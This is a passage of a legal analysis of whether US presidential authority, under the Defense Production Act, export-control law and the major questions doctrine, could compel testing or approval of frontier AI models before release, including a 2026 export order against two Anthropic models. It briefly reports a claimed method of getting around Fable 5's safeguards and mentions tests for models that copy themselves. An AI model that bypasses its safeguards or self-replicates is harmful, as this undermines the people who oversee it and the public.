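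Congress's failure to pass AI bills also weighs against a vetting order. In *West Virginia*, the Court held it against the agency that Congress had "conspicuously and repeatedly declined" to pass a similar program. AI bills that stalled without a vote are weaker evidence, for the same reasons they are weak evidence under *Youngstown*. But they do show that members of Congress consider AI testing a decision for Congress.

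Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion about a system in which developers would need the government's permission to train a model, release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or let customers use it over the internet. They conclude that the major questions doctrine and other rules of administrative law would require Congress to pass new legislation first. Because they consider approval a sound policy for dangerous models, their conclusion carries more weight than the same conclusion from opponents of regulation.

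An approval requirement would very likely count as a major question. A fixed 30-day wait is harder to classify because it would delay every covered release but give no official the power to stop one. A duty to report existing test results would probably not raise a major question by itself.

### Does the doctrine bind the President?

Lower courts have disagreed about whether the major questions doctrine applies to the President's orders. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated, and several contractors and states sued. The federal appeals courts for the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits applied the doctrine to his order. The Ninth Circuit held in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) that the doctrine does not restrain the President, who, unlike agency officials, answers to voters. It later vacated that decision because the mandate had ended.

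The tariff litigation has left the Ninth Circuit's argument with little support. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, the Federal Circuit raised serious concerns under the doctrine about the President's own action, with four of its 11 judges dissenting, according to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*. At the Supreme Court, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine directly to Trump. The three dissenters tested his tariffs against the usual four considerations before turning to foreign affairs, and did not suggest that Presidents are exempt. The other three justices reject the doctrine for both agencies and Presidents.

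Whether the major questions doctrine applies to the President is technically still open, because only three justices rested their votes on it. But a President would be unwise to count on an exemption. Having the Commerce Department issue the requirement instead would not help, since the doctrine developed in cases about agencies.

### Does a security purpose loosen the test?

A President would almost certainly defend a vetting order as a national security measure, and the votes look more promising for the President on that ground. In a footnote, Justice Kavanaugh counted at most three justices who would apply the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs. Three others do not accept the doctrine at all, and the three dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs. Since by his count six justices would not use it in such a case, he called the question at least open.

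But the President could escape the doctrine and still lose. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson were among those six, and they voted against the tariffs anyway. Even if the three dissenters sided with him on vetting, he would need two more votes, and to get them his reading of the statute would have to persuade justices who have no special sympathy for his claim.

The President might not keep all three dissenters' votes either. Kavanaugh stressed that the tariffs applied only to foreign goods, whereas an American developer's release of a model to American customers is a domestic transaction. The government could reply that foreign hackers will use the model too, and that *Hamdi* itself concerned a citizen held inside the United States. But Gorsuch pointed out that climate change and COVID-19 also crossed borders, and the Court still applied the doctrine to the rules on power plants and vaccines.

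Thomas's vote might be the hardest of the three to keep. In a separate dissent, he argued that Congress may let the President set import duties because importing is a privilege. But he also argued that Congress may not delegate, even in plain words, its core power to make rules for private conduct when people can lose their life, liberty or property for breaking them. A domestic approval requirement backed by fines looks very much like such a rule, so Thomas could firmly oppose it even though he took the broadest view of the President's power over tariffs.

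A security purpose helps the President's case most when the statute itself deals with foreign countries or military needs, and much less when he cites a foreign threat to justify using a general domestic statute.

### Why a report is easier to defend than an approval

Suppose a statute lets the Commerce Department obtain information from companies when national defense requires it, and the department orders frontier developers to submit the results of cyberattack tests they have already run. A court might never reach the major questions doctrine, because agencies have collected information from industry for generations, the cost of complying is mostly staff time, and the statute expressly mentions obtaining information. The court would read the statute in the ordinary way and ask whether these results are the kind of information Congress had in mind. The department would have a respectable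 case, though it could still lose, for example if the statute covered only companies that supply the armed forces.

If the department used the same statute to forbid any release until it had approved the results, it would have to argue that a power to ask questions includes a power to stop a product when the answers are unsatisfactory. Courts were skeptical of much smaller steps long before the doctrine had a name. Gorsuch described an 1857 Alabama case, *Ex parte Burnett*, in which the town of Cahaba had express authority to license liquor sellers and charged $1,000 for a license. The court held that so high a fee amounted to a ban, which the town had no express power to impose. The department's argument would be weaker than Cahaba's, because a statute about information doesn't include a power to license.

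If a statute lets the government prohibit a transaction, officials could argue that they may take the milder step of allowing it on condition that the company passes a test. The government made a similar argument for tariffs, which are milder than a ban on imports, and the Supreme Court rejected it because a tax is different in kind from a restriction. That reasoning would not rule out a testing condition, which is not a tax. But the officials' argument works only if the statute covers the model's release.

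Requirements to give testers access or to wait before release fall between the two extremes. A power to inspect a company's records or premises gives some support to a demand that testers be able to run an unreleased model, though this would be a new use of that power. A short wait might be accepted as part of a reporting system, because a report that arrives an hour before release is of little use. An agency could plausibly ask for the report a week ahead, but a 90-day wait would be harder to justify this way. If an agency barred developers from releasing a model until it had certified their report as complete, a judge would probably treat the rule as an approval requirement, whatever the agency called it.

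## Does the Defense Production Act authorize it?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government demand information from companies for national defense. Biden based his 2023 reporting rule on it, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. The act gives a President a reasonable basis for requiring notice and test results. But Congress wrote it to get things made, so it offers very little support for stopping the release of a finished model.

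### What the act contains

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. In 1953 it renewed only three of the act's seven titles, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. The expired provisions included the power to requisition private property, which Truman's lawyers had called too cumbersome to use against the steel companies.

Title I, which covers priorities and allocation, lets the government require a company to accept a federal contract and fill it before other orders. Trump used it during the pandemic to direct General Motors and General Electric to make ventilators, according to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus Center policy brief. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities. But to control what reaches the civilian market, the President must find that the item is "a scarce and critical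 material essential to the national defense", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand the supply of critical goods. In October 2026, for example, Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The government could make testing a condition of such funding for an AI developer, but Title III does not let it force a developer to take the money.

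The important power for vetting in Title VII is section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*. It lets the President obtain information and reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and inspect that person's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". The inquiry must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2017). Anyone who willfully refuses to comply can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

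Before starting an inquiry under Section 705, officials must define its purpose and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data, according to PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel* (2026). If CAISI has already tested a model by agreement, the developer could argue that the government already has adequate data.

The reach of all three titles depends on what "national defense" means, and the act defines it broadly. The definition, which Mehra quotes, covers "programs for military and energy production or construction" and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". The 1950 act covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness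 in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the September 11, 2001, attacks. Critical infrastructure can be physical or "cyber-based", so an order about models that can break into power grids or banking networks would fit the definition fairly well.

### Is the act still in force?

The DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and until November agencies could carry out existing priority contracts but not issue new ones (the law firm Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*). A law passed that November revived the act until January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). In December the annual defense bill extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

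Congress extended the act again in a stopgap spending bill, which moved its expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The act was therefore still in force in the first week of December 2026, but was due to expire within days.

Section 705 might outlast the rest of the act, because it applies while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A developer could answer that Congress exempted four provisions from the expiry date and that section 705 is not one of them. Even if section 705 survives, it covers only information needed to administer or enforce the act, and there is much less to administer once the government can't issue new priority orders. A renewed statute would be a better basis for a lasting reporting rule.

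A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Biden's reporting rule

Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 is the only attempt so far to use the DPA for vetting. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". AGORA's copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), describes these as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by automating cyberattacks.

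The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers), or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so it could cover a specialized model far smaller than a leading chatbot. Both thresholds were temporary, and the Secretary of Commerce could replace them.

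Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous capabilities and flaws, and what the company had done to reduce the risks

Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

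The order required companies to report test results but not to get government approval. A company that had filed its reports could release its model the same day, even if the results were alarming. The order also did not require companies to let federal testers use their models. It is less clear whether companies had to run tests. Twenty state attorneys general, in a letter Chilson quotes, read the order as requiring both testing and reporting. But until NIST published guidance on red-team testing, companies had to report only the results of tests they had already conducted. After that, they had to report results "based on" the guidance, which is easier to read as a duty to test.

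The Commerce Department began implementing the requirement in early 2024. Boak (2024) reports in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had by then agreed on categories of safety tests but did not have to follow a common standard. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to meet that bar. His description sounded more like an approval standard than anything in the order, which gave officials no way to stop a company that fell short.

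In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed making the reporting requirement permanent. Each quarter, companies would have told BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any qualifying computing cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about security, ownership of model weights and test results, which they would have had 30 days to answer. BIS proposed adding these duties to its existing regulations on industrial-base surveys, the questionnaires the government uses to find out what American industry can produce.

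BIS never finalized the rule, and Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 before any court had ruled on section 4.2. Republicans and the industry had seen this use of the DPA as overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. But the rescission did not change section 705, so a later President could try again while the act remains in force.

### Was the reporting rule lawful?

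The government's best argument for the rule is that industrial-base surveys are broad and well established. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon launched a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what was holding back 3D printing for defense, according to Newsroom America. The government could present a questionnaire for AI developers as the same kind of survey, sent to far fewer companies.

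Chilson objected that Biden's order demanded confidential documents from companies that might not have a government contract. Section 705 covers "any person", which largely answers that objection. A survey limited to existing contractors would also miss firms that the military might need in a crisis.

He also argued that the DPA is an emergency power and that AI presented no emergency. Parts of the act do apply only in emergencies, but section 705 does not mention one, and the act's stated purposes include meeting defense needs in peacetime. H.R. 7688 would limit Title I priorities to declared emergencies and disasters. Congress would have little reason to consider that change if the whole act already required an emergency.

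The government has more difficulty explaining what the information is for. Chilson says that surveys under section 705 usually help officials decide where to spend Title III money, and thought that Biden's order would discourage production by burdening the largest models. Mehra adds that AI is not in short supply, since the market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order. Ball and Frazier similarly read the power as a way to find weak points in supply chains that could affect the country's readiness for war.

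BIS answered this objection when it proposed its rule. It said that defense companies were building AI into military equipment, so the government needed to know whether American developers could supply safe and reliable models. It is reasonable to treat safety and reliability as part of an industry's capabilities. A survey of ammunition makers would be of limited use if it counted shells but not duds. The Pentagon likewise has good cause to ask whether a foreign spy could steal or tamper with a model it plans to rely on.

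The argument works less well for some of the tests. Testing whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen concerns the product's danger to the public and has little to do with supplying AI to the military. For such tests the government would have to rely on other parts of the definition, such as homeland security or critical infrastructure protection. A model's ability to attack a power grid clearly bears on protecting the grid, but its tendency to give biased answers about job applicants does not.

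Mehra sees this as the main problem with Biden's order, which she says rested on vague worries about ethics, transparency and bias. But most of the language she cites comes from the opening sections of a long order that covers many subjects. Section 4.2 refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and its interim list of tests covers biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and models that might copy themselves. The influence tests are the hardest to connect to defense, but the others are much closer to the act's purposes than she suggests.

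Mehra also accepts that the wording of section 705 is broad and that a narrower order could survive. Drawing on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision about President Clinton's use of a procurement statute, she argues that a President must show a clear connection between an order and the purposes of the statute it relies on. She would also require a specific threat and a tangible defense need. By these standards, an order requiring developers to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries could be lawful. Her argument therefore leaves room for a reporting duty about cyber capabilities, even though she criticizes Biden's order.

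Biden's order is also open to challenge because it required reporting "on an ongoing basis", whereas industrial-base surveys are normally occasional. Section 705 lets the President issue regulations and require people to keep records, which suggests that a continuing duty is possible. Still, a quarterly report with no end date looks more like supervising an industry than studying it. A survey for each new generation of models, or a rule that expires after a few years, would be easier to defend.

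### Does section 705 cover the model itself?

If the Commerce Department used section 705 to demand access to an unreleased model for testing, it could argue that model weights count as information or records because they are numbers in a file. It could also argue that a model is property, which section 705 lets the President inspect, and that the only sensible way to inspect a model is to run it.

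These arguments are plausible, but how far they go depends on the kind of access:

- A demand that the company answer written questions about the model is an ordinary use of section 705.
- A demand that officials watch the company's staff run a test is close to a factory inspection.
- A demand that CAISI run its own attacks on the model for several weeks, on the company's servers, is a considerable stretch, because the testers would be using the product as well as looking at it.
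- A demand for a copy of the weights is the hardest to defend, because the government would be acquiring the product itself.

The act's history weakens the case for using it to demand a model's weights. Congress let the separate power to requisition property expire, so a judge would be reluctant to find a substitute for it in a section about investigations and records. The government could reply that taking a copy isn't requisitioning, because the developer keeps the original. But a developer would be unlikely to accept that argument if the copy leaked.

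A developer may also have to prepare a version of its model with reduced safeguards just for CAISI's tests. Section 705 lets officials inspect what a company has and require new reports, but it does not obviously let them order the company to build something new for an inspection.

Ball and Frazier conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". That seems right if the government demands the weights, and probably right if it demands extended testing. Their conclusion is less relevant to a requirement to report test results, because the developer would provide information but keep the model.

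### Could Title I compel access or delay?

Title I may also give the government a way to access unreleased models. The Defense Department could place a priority order for a testing service, such as four weeks' use of an unreleased model at a stated price, and require the developer to fill that order before its commercial work.

The developer could object that it does not sell access to unfinished models. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. The government might answer that several developers already give CAISI this kind of access, so they can provide it. The government would also have to show that the order promotes national defense. That would be fairly easy for a model the Army was thinking of buying, but much harder for a rule covering every frontier model. Ball and Frazier doubt that the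 government could meet this test without a direct connection to a specific defense effort.

Title I is a poor basis for delaying a model's release. Priority orders make sense when a company can't serve everyone at once. For example, a ventilator that goes to one hospital can't go to another. But a developer can release a model to the public without reducing the government's access to it. The only real conflict would be over computing power, if the developer didn't have enough for both. The government could then claim some of that capacity for defense work, which might delay the release but would not require the model to be vetted.

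The allocation power has a similar problem. Its purpose is to help the government obtain enough of something scarce, whereas an order to hold back a dangerous model would aim to keep other people from having it. A President would have to find that the model was a scarce material and that its public release would leave the military short of it. It is hard to imagine evidence for either finding.

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic raised the question of how far Title I reaches. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use the DPA to force it to provide Claude without those restrictions. Dario Amodei,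 Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic still refused, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company without invoking the act.

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on a model, not a safety test, so the episode is only indirect evidence about vetting. A priority order for the version of Claude that Anthropic already sold would have been a fairly normal use of Title I. An order for a version without the restrictions would have demanded a product the company did not offer, and an order for an unreleased model has the same problem. If a court accepted the Pentagon's theory, the government would have a better argument for compelling access to models that the military wants to use, but it would still have no power over the release of those models to everyone else.

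No court has had to decide whether the DPA authorizes mandatory vetting. According to Axios, Trump had still not invoked the DPA to regulate AI as of July 2026, although developers were under heavy pressure to cooperate with the government.

### A verdict on each duty

These verdicts assume that the DPA is in force and that the order deals with a defense risk, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

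| Duty | Best basis in the DPA | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the government | Section 705 | Probably lawful. A notice of planned training or release is a short report, and section 705 expressly covers reports. |
| Report test results | Section 705 | Probably lawful for tests the company has already run, if they bear on national defense. A duty to run new tests is more doubtful. |
| Give access for testing | Section 705 inspection, or a Title I order for a model the military may buy | Doubtful as a general rule. Supervised access at the company is the most defensible form, and a demand for the weights would probably fail. |
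| Wait a set period | None, beyond a deadline for filing a report before release | Probably unlawful. A few days' notice might pass as part of a reporting rule, but a fixed 30-day hold would be very hard to justify. |
| Obtain approval | None | Almost certainly unlawful. No title makes the sale of a commercial product depend on an official's consent, and the major questions doctrine would make a court less willing to infer such a power. |

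## Do export-control laws authorize it?

Unlike the DPA, export controls let officials forbid a transaction until they have licensed it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used this power against two of Anthropic's models, and within hours nobody outside the company could use either. The order came closer to an approval requirement than anything the federal government had previously imposed on an AI developer. Its legal basis was doubtful because someone who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, and BIS had long considered remote use of software not to be an export. The government lifted the order before any court ruled on it.

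### How export licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the President broad authority over exports of items that have both civilian and military uses, and unlike the DPA it has no expiration date. BIS carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company that wants to know whether it needs a license has to answer four questions:

1. Is the item subject to the regulations? They cover commodities, software and technology. The statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Blueprints are a typical example.
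2. Is the company exporting it? Sending an item abroad is an export. The rules also cover reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers from one holder to another inside a foreign country.
3. Does the item have an entry on the BIS control list? Each entry has a classification number, and the destination usually determines whether the exporter needs a license.
4. If the item is not on the list, does the buyer or the intended use call for a license anyway? Sales to a foreign army's spies, for example, can require one whatever the item is.

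Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. For example, if an engineer in Ohio shows controlled designs to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule does not count US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons.

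BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, telling it that it now needs a license for a specified export. The letter takes effect immediately, without a public proposal or comment period. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Published material falls outside the regulations altogether. For AI this matters most with open-weight models, whose developers post the weights for anyone to download.

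The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put model weights on its control list only once, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule dealt mostly with chips but also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting rule. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a developer would have needed a license to send such weights to any country, with generous exceptions. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could have sent weights to most places without a license if the recipient stored them in a secure facility. BIS would have denied licenses by default for China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

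The rule did not cover published weights or any closed model weaker than the best open one. Its conditions concerned who would hold the weights and how they would guard them, not how the model performed in safety tests. Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so it is unknown whether the rule would have survived a lawsuit.

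### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that made testing voluntary. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to two models it had just released, including its own foreign employees in the United States. BIS gave the company about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a customer's complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic could not reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

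Anthropic and the government disagreed about what had prompted the export controls. Rozenshtein reports the government's version, as given by David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Anthropic refused. He described the weakness as serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and said the government turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

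Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other companies' public models could find without any bypass. It added that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and that none of them had found a universal method of defeating the safeguards. Anthropic conceded that someone probably would one day, and said it relied on monitoring to catch whoever did.

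Outsiders could not settle this dispute because the government published no findings. Some reporting suggested another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account had a single source and that Anthropic said the government never raised the matter.

Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI policy, also distinguishes two standards the government might have applied. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Under a capability standard, they restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if rival models have it too. Anthropic's defense assumes the incremental-risk standard. The case for the capability standard is that nobody can take back an ability once it has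 spread, so officials who wait for proof may act too late.

The government's conduct is hard to reconcile with either standard. According to Rozenshtein, it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. A capability standard would have covered those models too, while an incremental standard would have required evidence that Fable could do something they could not. The government may have had such evidence and kept it secret. But without a published standard, other developers could not tell what would lead it to send them a similar letter.

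On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second one. It exempted "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. Anthropic said the approved users were US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

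*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, after 18 days. In mid-July, S&P Global (2026) still called the reversal partial. Anthropic has since said that the government lifted its restrictions on both models (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom*).

In July the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, answered questions about the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler said their approval is not needed for is-informed letters and that no interagency review had taken place. He denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, but would not say whether there had been one. He said it rested on the government's evaluation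 of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

### Did the two cited provisions support the order?

Lutnick's letter cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which deals with foreign military intelligence, and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA that deals with emerging technology.

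Section 744.22(b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. The version on the BIS website lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus countries in two other groups, such as Iran and North Korea. It defines these services narrowly, as intelligence or reconnaissance organizations of the armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU.

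Mayer Brown accepts that the reported abilities of these models gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military spies. The rule applies to those spies wherever they are, so it would cover a GRU officer who opened an account from Paris. Since Anthropic could not tell who was behind each account, Commerce had some reason to look beyond users in Moscow and Beijing.

Even so, the order covered every foreign person, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The rule concerns specific exports and named countries, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off a hospital in Denmark. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The rule also doesn't mention criminals or terrorists, so it was a poor fit if officials mainly feared that those groups would use the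 models for cyberattacks.

Section 4817(b)(1) describes something close to an is-informed letter, but it applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to the full text on FindLaw. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies, including through "interim controls" such as informing a person that a license is required. Subsection (a) requires an interagency process to identify technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would hold back its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading abroad. The process must also include a public comment period.

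Commerce would therefore have to show that this process had identified frontier models, or a broader category that includes them, before June 12. Kessler's testimony makes that harder to believe, although he was talking about the letter itself and did not rule out an earlier decision. Without an earlier decision, Commerce could not use the interim power. Congress let the Secretary act before issuing a full regulation, but still required the Secretary to identify the technology first, with other agencies and after public comment.

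Two other parts of section 4817 cause trouble for the order:

- In setting the level of control, the Secretary must take into account which countries already face export restrictions, and who might use the technology and for what. An order that treated Canadians and Chinese intelligence officers alike shows little sign of that.
- The Secretary may not use this section to control technology described in section 1702(b), a list of exemptions in the emergency-powers law IEEPA. The list includes "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review says that the EAR lacks this limit, which is true of the regulations in general, but Congress wrote it into the very section that Lutnick cited.

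It is unsettled whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials. If a court ruled that they do, Commerce could not use section 4817 for this purpose and would have to rely on the military-intelligence rule alone.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Both provisions apply only if there is an export. Rozenshtein calls the government's legal framework "facially plausible". Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control, and the government's case differs for each.

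#### The weights

A model's weights fit most easily into export law. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, so sending the file to a laboratory in another country looks like an ordinary export of technology. But the weights stay on the servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein worries that it would shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem the government had complained about.

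#### The answers

A model's answers do reach the user, so Anthropic has clearly released them. If a foreign customer obtained working instructions for equipment or software that BIS controls, those instructions might be "technology" as the law defines it. This is probably the government's best argument. A consultant who sent the same instructions abroad could need a license, and there seems to be little reason to exempt a company because software wrote them.

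But the theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter required a license for the models, not for any category of answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help someone build or use. Mayer Brown makes the same criticism and adds that the EAR uses the word "required" where the statute uses "necessary", so Commerce would have to explain which controlled items these models are required for.

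Most chatbot questions have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. To ban all foreign access because of a few dangerous answers, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the legal argument depends on facts the two sides disputed.

#### Access to the running model

Lutnick's letter treated access itself as the export. Rozenshtein thinks it "far from clear" that this is right, and the other two analyses are more skeptical. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use remotely. Mayer Brown reads them as consistently saying that remote use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the agency's website in June 2026, and cloud companies had relied on them for years.

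The agency made this change in a confidential letter to one company. Agencies may change their positions, but judges tend to distrust unexplained changes that upset arrangements the agency encouraged.

In 2016 BIS also explained what counts as releasing technology to someone. The technology must actually be revealed, so briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it is not necessarily a release. A Harvard Law Review essay applies this to Fable 5. A user types a prompt and reads a reply, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Calling that a release of the model is, in the essay's words, "a considerable stretch".

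Commerce could answer by pointing to distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. After enough questions, the rival has something close to the technology without having received any files.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing AI models to older software, which reaches most customers as object code, the version that a computer runs and that people can barely read. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The chance that someone might laboriously extract a secret therefore does not turn an ordinary use into a release. The comparison is good but not perfect, since distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing a program, and the exclusion helps only with foreigners inside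 the United States. Still, a developer can detect and block a customer who sends millions of suspicious queries. Distillation is a reason to control that customer, but it hardly shows that a lawyer in Toronto who asks one question has received a copy of Fable 5.

The definition of technology gives the government little support. It includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown found that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone could have meant it to cover chatbots.

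Anthropic also had an argument, which Harvard Law Review considers plausible, that the exclusion for published material covered Fable 5. By itself the argument looks weak, because Anthropic kept the weights secret and customers could not pass the model on. But Commerce has a problem whether or not letting someone use a model counts as releasing it. If it does, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public on an enormous scale, and the model starts to look published. If it does not, the order had no export to control.

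#### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power.

The bill is a moderately strong sign, because a whole chamber voted for it and it matches what BIS had told companies since 2009. But one chamber can't change the law, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power they think an agency already has. A judge would probably mention the bill only after reaching a conclusion on other grounds.

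If Congress enacted the bill, the government would have a much stronger argument on the access question. It would still need to show that the model is an item subject to the EAR, and the new power would still concern access by foreigners.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, and they could no longer do their jobs, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On June 23 the company asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to set the order aside and said it would also seek a temporary ban on enforcement. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable,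 and existential".

Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the APA allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that IEEPA did not authorize the order because that law exempts informational materials. It also invoked the major questions doctrine.

The ECRA argument was the strongest of these. Legion could describe the gap between the order and its legal basis concretely, since nobody had suggested that its programmers in Canada worked for Chinese or Russian military intelligence. The APA claim was less certain because ECRA exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary APA review.

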